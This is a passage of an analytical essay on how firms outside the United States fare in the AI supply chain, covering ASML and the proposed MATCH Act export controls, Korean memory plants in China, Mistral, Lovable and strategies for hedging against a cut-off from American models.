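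This avoids a formal ban, but a company that couldn't buy new chips would hardly feel free to refuse. It would also require Nvidia to put the project ahead of its largest customers. In 2024 Belfield could present this as a late stage of a gradual process. But by 2026 the large cloud companies had built most of the capacity the project would need, which makes them harder to displace.

MacAskill proposes offering companies contracts for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford, but the project would own the models. A developer that now keeps an estimated $42 of every $100 its customers spend would become a contractor working for a fee. Bostrom doubts that the leading firms would prefer this to running their own projects, and they seem unlikely to accept it unless governments force them or they come to fear racing each other.

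Bostrom's plan is the easiest to start because it can leave several companies in competition, but it also does the least to slow a dangerous race. A single-company version would need mergers, exemptions from competition law and restrictions on everyone else. The bridge powers would have to persuade leading researchers to leave American companies by offering good salaries, enough chips and a mission they believed in, but would not need those companies to stop.

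No proposal gives China much reason to stop its own work. Under MacAskill's plan, China could stay in good standing by giving up unauthorised frontier training, and it would receive about $900 million of each $100 billion in profit. It could buy more shares, but the United States would still have most of the votes. China would also have to trust the project not to use AGI against it.

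## What do firms outside the United States gain and give up?

No jointly owned AI project exists yet, so firms outside the United States are limited to supplying American AI companies, hosting their data centres, building products on their models, or developing models of their own. Suppliers have earned the most so far, but some have lost part of their Chinese business because of export controls.

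### ASML's orders and its Chinese customers

ASML sold €11.7 billion of machines and services in the third quarter of 2026 and made a net profit of €5 billion, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. A year earlier, ASML (2025) had reported sales of €7.5 billion and a net profit of €2.1 billion. ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, but its customers keep increasing their forecasts of how many machines they will need.

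The Dutch government began limiting ASML's sales to China well before this boom. In 2019, under American pressure, it allowed the company's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China to lapse, and ASML has never delivered one there. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for its allies. American toolmakers then complained that foreign competitors could take their Chinese orders, and in January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to impose similar controls. Japan's rules, covering 23 types of equipment, took effect that July. In September the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's better immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and can make fairly advanced chips. It extended the requirement to two older models a year later.

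In December 2024 Washington extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment but exempted countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. The exemption rewarded them for cooperating, since their governments kept the right to decide on licences. The American equipment controls have not changed much since then, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

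The table shows China's share of ASML's sales. The figures up to 2024 come from Caixin Global (2026), those for machines in 2024 and 2025 come from Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*, and the 2026 figure is ASML's forecast. Caixin Global describes the quarterly figures as shares of revenue, but ASML's quarterly breakdown by country covers only machines.

| Period | Share of machine sales | Share of all sales |
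| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2023 | 8% | |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% | |
| 2023 | | 29% |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% |
| 2025 | 33% | |
| 2026 (forecast) | | about 20% |

The controls at first coincided with a surge in ASML's sales to China. Chinese chipmakers had reason to buy before the rules tightened, and ASML was delivering older orders it had lacked the capacity to fill. The later fall in China's share of ASML's sales exaggerates the loss, because sales elsewhere grew so fast. Machine sales to China fell by roughly a tenth, from about €8.9 billion in 2024 to €8.1 billion in 2025, while ASML's total sales rose by 15.6%.

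So far, ASML has gained far more from AI than it has lost in China. But it can't fully replace Chinese orders by selling the same machines to TSMC, because AI chipmakers mainly need extreme ultraviolet machines, while China buys older kinds.

### What the MATCH Act would press allies to do

A bill in Congress would make the controls much stricter. As introduced in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls. Those governments would have to refuse licences for all immersion machines going to China, except those going to existing foreign-owned plants. They would also have to stop their firms from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip plants.

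If an ally didn't comply, the United States would have to control that country's exports itself, either directly or by restricting the use of American components in its machines. The threat is credible because ASML makes the light source for its extreme ultraviolet machines in San Diego. The United States could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking concrete steps to comply. It could lift its controls once the ally adopted matching ones. The law would expire after five years.

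The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The text includes a version of the MATCH Act and could reach a House vote within days, according to 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*. It also covers machines that bond chips together, of which BESI of the Netherlands and Hanmi of South Korea are leading suppliers. The day before the release, a senator's remarks had suggested that the MATCH Act might be delayed until 2027.

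The MATCH Act's stated aim is to stop China from buying from foreign suppliers what American suppliers may not sell it. Such purchases also put American producers at a disadvantage, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. ASML would lose up to $9 billion in sales under the law, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That is close to everything it sells in China. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the law would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang (2026), *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, relaying Reuters in a Chinese state-run newspaper). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Chinese toolmakers would certainly have more customers if ASML had to leave the Chinese market.

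The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has sought help from Germany, France and the European Commission. If the bill passes, he plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and may consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes 'America First' tech*, 2026, which also relays Reuters). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December, after the text came out (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

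### Why Toshiba and Kongsberg broke ranks

The United States had similar disputes with its allies during the Cold War. From 1949 they coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee that met in Paris and was not established by treaty. Its members agreed on common lists of controlled goods by consensus, and each government enforced them under its own law.

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Soviet shipyard four large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The export papers described the machines as simpler models that were legal to sell. The contract was worth about $17 million.

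An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, and the public learned of it in 1987. American officials warned that the US Navy might have to spend billions of dollars to regain its ability to track Soviet submarines. They may have overstated the harm, since the Soviet Union had begun building quieter submarines before the machines arrived. Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and the chairman and president of Toshiba, Toshiba Machine's parent company, resigned.

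The two firms kept all the revenue from the sale, while the cost fell mainly on the US Navy. Governments face a weaker version of the same incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing a sale costs a member country $17 million and saves the alliance $300 million in defence spending. If the member's share of those savings is 3%, or $9 million, refusing leaves it $8 million worse off, even though the alliance as a whole gains $283 million. The member will be tempted to approve the sale, or at least not to check the paperwork closely.

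The United States also tried to impose its rules on allied firms in 1982, when the Reagan administration barred European companies from using American technology in turbines for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver the turbines anyway, and the administration dropped the ban after five months. The United States has a stronger position today because ASML can't quickly replace its American components, but a law that punishes ASML for using those components also gives it a reason to use fewer.

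### Has anyone offered compensation?

The United States has not publicly offered to compensate ASML or the Netherlands for lost Chinese sales. The MATCH Act as introduced mentions "incentives" for allies only as a subject for a briefing to Congress, and it provides no money.

As a rough estimate, fair compensation for ASML would be at most about $4.75 billion a year. Losing all $9 billion in sales at risk would reduce its gross profit by that much, given its 2025 gross margin of 52.8%. The loss could be smaller, because ASML could use some of the freed capacity to serve other customers.

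The threat in the bill makes such a payment less likely. Suppose the allied controls are worth 9 to the United States and cost the Netherlands 5. If the Netherlands could refuse, an agreement would create a surplus of 4. Under Nash's rule, each side would get half of it, so the United States would pay the Netherlands 7, enough to cover its loss of 5 and give it 2 more. Now suppose the United States can impose the controls itself but would lose 3 from damaged relations. Without an agreement, it would get 6 and the Netherlands would still lose 5. An agreement would then save only that 3, and splitting it equally would reduce the payment to 1.5.

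The United States has subsidised allied suppliers to reduce its own dependence on the countries where they are based. In 2024 it awarded $6.6 billion to TSMC, about $4.75 billion to Samsung and up to $458 million to SK Hynix for plants in America. Because the grants help pay for expensive American factories, they would do little to compensate a government whose firms have lost sales in China.

### TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix

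TSMC had to give up one of its largest customers in 2020, when American rules stopped it from making chips for Huawei. Huawei had provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue the year before. Apple, AMD and others soon used the capacity, and AI orders have since far outweighed the loss. TSMC still risks being penalized under the American rules. Reuters reported in April 2025 that it could face a fine of $1 billion or more because a chip it had made for another Chinese company ended up in a Huawei AI processor.

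South Korea's memory makers have a harder problem, because they own large plants in China that need new American equipment. Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. SK Hynix makes flash memory in Dalian and working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi.

The United States exempted these plants for a year when it introduced its controls in October 2022. In 2023 it gave them standing permission to receive equipment, but in August 2025 it announced that this would end. Since January 2026 the companies have needed yearly permits, and TSMC's Nanjing plant faces the same system. 권 reports that the 2027 permits had still not arrived on 9 December. The MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned plants, as 홍 (2026) also reports in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외*, but they would still need the yearly permits.

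A one-year permit makes it risky to invest in equipment that takes years to pay for itself. Samsung and SK Hynix have responded by spending more on their Chinese flash memory plants through 2027, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool risks* (Wang, 2026). Upgrading now makes sense if they expect the rules to tighten, much as Chinese chipmakers had reason to buy ASML's machines early.

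The United States may have lost a large investment because of the controls. Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK Hynix, had considered spending $45 billion on two flash memory plants in New York. It wanted to expand the Dalian plant first and use the income to help pay for them, but the US government withheld approval for the equipment. The project also faced a year-end deadline for a tax incentive (Wang, 2026, *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*). The main federal tax credit for chip plants covers 35% of qualifying investment, which would be $15.75 billion if all $45 billion qualified.

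Reuters reported in early December that Solidigm had ended its option to lease the land (cited in Ma, 2026, *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*). Solidigm and SK Hynix say they never confirmed a specific plan, so New York might not have got the plants even with a permit for Dalian. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, uses the dispute to argue that Washington needs Korean firms more than its policy suggests. The argument is most convincing for high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung and SK Hynix dominate, and weaker for flash memory, which has more suppliers.

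Joining has paid well despite these costs, as SK Hynix's high profits in 2025 show. The Korean government probably has its best chance to ask for longer permits now, while American companies can't get enough memory chips.

### The data centre hosts

Nscale gained a large customer at Narvik in September 2025, when Microsoft agreed to rent computing there for about $6.2 billion over five years. A contract of that size helps a young company borrow money and get a place in the queue for Nvidia's chips.

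But Nscale depends on American firms for its chips, and its main customer, Microsoft, is also American. Its hardware loses value quickly, so if Microsoft left after five years, Nscale would be offering old processors to new customers. It also competes with Microsoft, which sells cloud services throughout Europe. Synergy Research Group, which tracks the cloud market, estimated in 2025 that European providers had about 15% of their home market, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70%.

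G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, had to choose between American and Chinese technology. It agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments, including a stake in ByteDance. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and has since said it will invest $15.2 billion in the Emirates between 2023 and 2029, including the G42 investment. In 2025 the US government licensed chip exports to both Microsoft's sites there and G42.

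G42 got capital and better chips than it could have bought from China. It now has few alternatives if Washington stops issuing licences, because going back to Huawei would mean replacing its hardware and probably losing Microsoft. Smaller operators in Malaysia gave up less to join but also received less. They now need licences from which American-owned competitors are exempt, and they may lose Chinese tenants.

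### Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the best-known developer of general AI models outside the United States and China. It publishes the weights of many of its models and sells stronger ones that customers can run on their own machines. A bank or ministry that runs a model this way keeps its data in-house and can continue using the model if the US government cuts off American services.

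In September 2025 Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. ASML contributed €1.3 billion of that and became the largest shareholder, with about 11%. In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips. Its annualized revenue was then more than $400 million. Mistral has probably grown since, but Anthropic took in that much revenue in less than three days on average during the third quarter of 2026.

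Even Mistral is only partly independent of American companies. Its chips come from Nvidia, which is also a shareholder, and it sells partly through Microsoft's cloud. If the US government refused licences for new chips, Mistral could still run and improve its models on the chips it already has, but it would fall further behind. Mistral also gave up the easier business of reselling American models, which other companies pay to train.

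Abecassis and colleagues judge that a national champion of this kind would stay behind the frontier and give its country only partial sovereignty, and that it might need a lot of foreign ownership. They propose a joint project instead, which gives them a reason to stress these weaknesses. They also credit Mistral with coming fairly close to frontier performance for much less money. A model several months behind the frontier may be good enough for a customer that mainly wants control over its data.

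### Building on American models

Lovable, a Stockholm company whose product turns written descriptions into working software, shows how quickly a firm can grow using other companies' models. It launched the product in late 2024 and relies heavily on Anthropic's models. By November 2025 its annualised revenue was $200 million, and the next month investors valued it at $6.6 billion. Annualised revenue passed $400 million in early 2026, about the same as Mistral's, though Lovable had not trained a frontier model or built a data centre.

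The comparison makes Lovable look stronger than it is, because Lovable passes on a large part of its revenue to the model developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a company charges a customer $100, pays $45 for the models and spends $30 on everything else, leaving a profit of $25. If the developer raises its price by a third, to $60, the profit falls to $10.

The developer can also enter the market, as Anthropic has done with its own coding tools. If its computing costs are 58% of what it charges, as in Anthropic's third quarter, the $45 of model use costs it about $26. With the same $30 of other expenses, it could sell a similar product for $75 and earn $19, while the independent company would only break even at that price. Lovable's best protection is that several developers want its business and Lovable can move work between their models.

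The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's newest models did limited damage to companies of this kind because older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that allied businesses lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. A company that had promised its customers the newest model would have had to explain the failure and perhaps compensate them, with no way to recover anything from the developer.

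### Alternatives to a single American supplier

The cheapest safeguard against losing access to a model is to use several suppliers. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year keeping its product working on a second model, and a three-week cut-off without one would cost it $6 million. The second model is worth having if the chance of a cut-off is above one in six a year. But a second American model protects only against trouble at one developer. If the US government restricted all American models at once, the company would need a model it could run itself or buy from another country.

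Chinese open-weight models are the strongest of these. Woodward and Rogoyski find that they are more capable than many people assume but also carry more political risk than assumed, partly because the US government may restrict their use.

China may now also restrict the AI technology that firms outside the United States can use. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies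 in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

A European company could therefore keep using Kimi K3, whose weights are already public, but the model will fall behind newer ones, and the company can't be sure of getting its successors. The draft also controls models that run abroad but not hosted access, so in the worst case a foreign customer would depend on a Chinese provider as it now depends on an American one.

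The draft rule could also affect memory makers. According to *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026), the rule would require a licence to export a wafer-bonding method used to make flash memory. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly agreed to license patents from YMTC, a Chinese memory maker that developed such a method. If so, they may soon need Beijing's permission to use Chinese know-how in South Korea, in addition to the permission they already need from Washington to equip their plants in China.

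Pooling money helps more with training a model than with running one. Abecassis and colleagues explain that the cost of training doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, whereas the cost of running it rises with use. They project that a leading training run in 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, so ten countries splitting it equally would pay $660 million each. If those countries bought computing together to serve their own users, they would still need about as many chips as if they bought separately. A joint order might get them chips sooner, but Nvidia has little reason to offer a discount while chips are scarce.

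Buyers that pool their purchases of model access are harder to cut off. A developer or a government can cut off one hospital with little consequence, but cutting off a group of ten countries would start a diplomatic crisis. However, a group that depended on one contract would lose access for all its members if that contract ended, so it would still need a second supplier.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several of these measures. They think most countries can realistically control how a model is run but not keep pace with the leaders in training one. A company can apply the same idea cheaply by using American models for most work and keeping a tested open-weight model for services that must not be interrupted.

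### Four strategies under three events

The table compares a licensee that pays for American models, a joint-venture partner, a supplier and an independent developer. SoftBank's sales venture with OpenAI is the example of a joint venture.

| | Access stays steady | The United States suddenly cuts off its best models | The American lead narrows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensee (Lovable) | Grows fast with little capital, but pays the developer for every use | Loses quality at once, then moves to older or foreign models | Gets more choice and lower prices |
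| Joint-venture partner (SoftBank) | Gets half of what is left after paying for the model | Has customers and staff but nothing to sell them | Can demand a lower price for the model, though customers can also leave |
| Supplier (ASML) | Gets record orders but sells less in China | Loses little unless American chip orders fall | Probably faces stricter limits on sales to China |
| Independent (Mistral) | Remains small beside its American rivals | Gains customers, but may be unable to buy more chips | Can catch up more cheaply, but so can its competitors |

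Suppliers do best in the first two cases, because American companies need their products whether or not foreigners can use the resulting models. Their main danger is a narrowing lead over China. Washington is more likely to tighten controls on chipmaking machines when Chinese models are close behind, even if China narrowed the gap through distillation or better training methods rather than better chips.

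The joint-venture partner has the most to lose from a cut-off. SoftBank's venture would run out of products, and its large stake in OpenAI would probably lose value at the same time if OpenAI lost its foreign customers. A licensee with no shares and several suppliers could recover sooner.

The choice between licensing and independence depends on how likely a cut-off is. Suppose a licensee earns 20 in a normal year and loses 30 in a year with a long cut-off, while an independent developer earns 8 in a normal year and 25 in a year when its rivals' customers need a new supplier. If the chance of a cut-off is *p*, licensing is better as long as

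20(1 − *p*) − 30*p* > 8(1 − *p*) + 25*p*,

which means *p* must be below about 18%. These numbers are invented, and the independent's gain would be smaller if Washington stopped selling it chips at the same time. But they suggest why few firms choose independence after a single withdrawal that lasted less than three weeks. A second one would change the calculation, especially if it covered older models too.

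Firms can also combine strategies. ASML earns most of its money by supplying the American-led chain, but it also owns part of Mistral, a European developer that would benefit if that chain became less reliable. The stake is a small hedge, since the €1.3 billion ASML paid for it is a fraction of the yearly sales it could lose in China.
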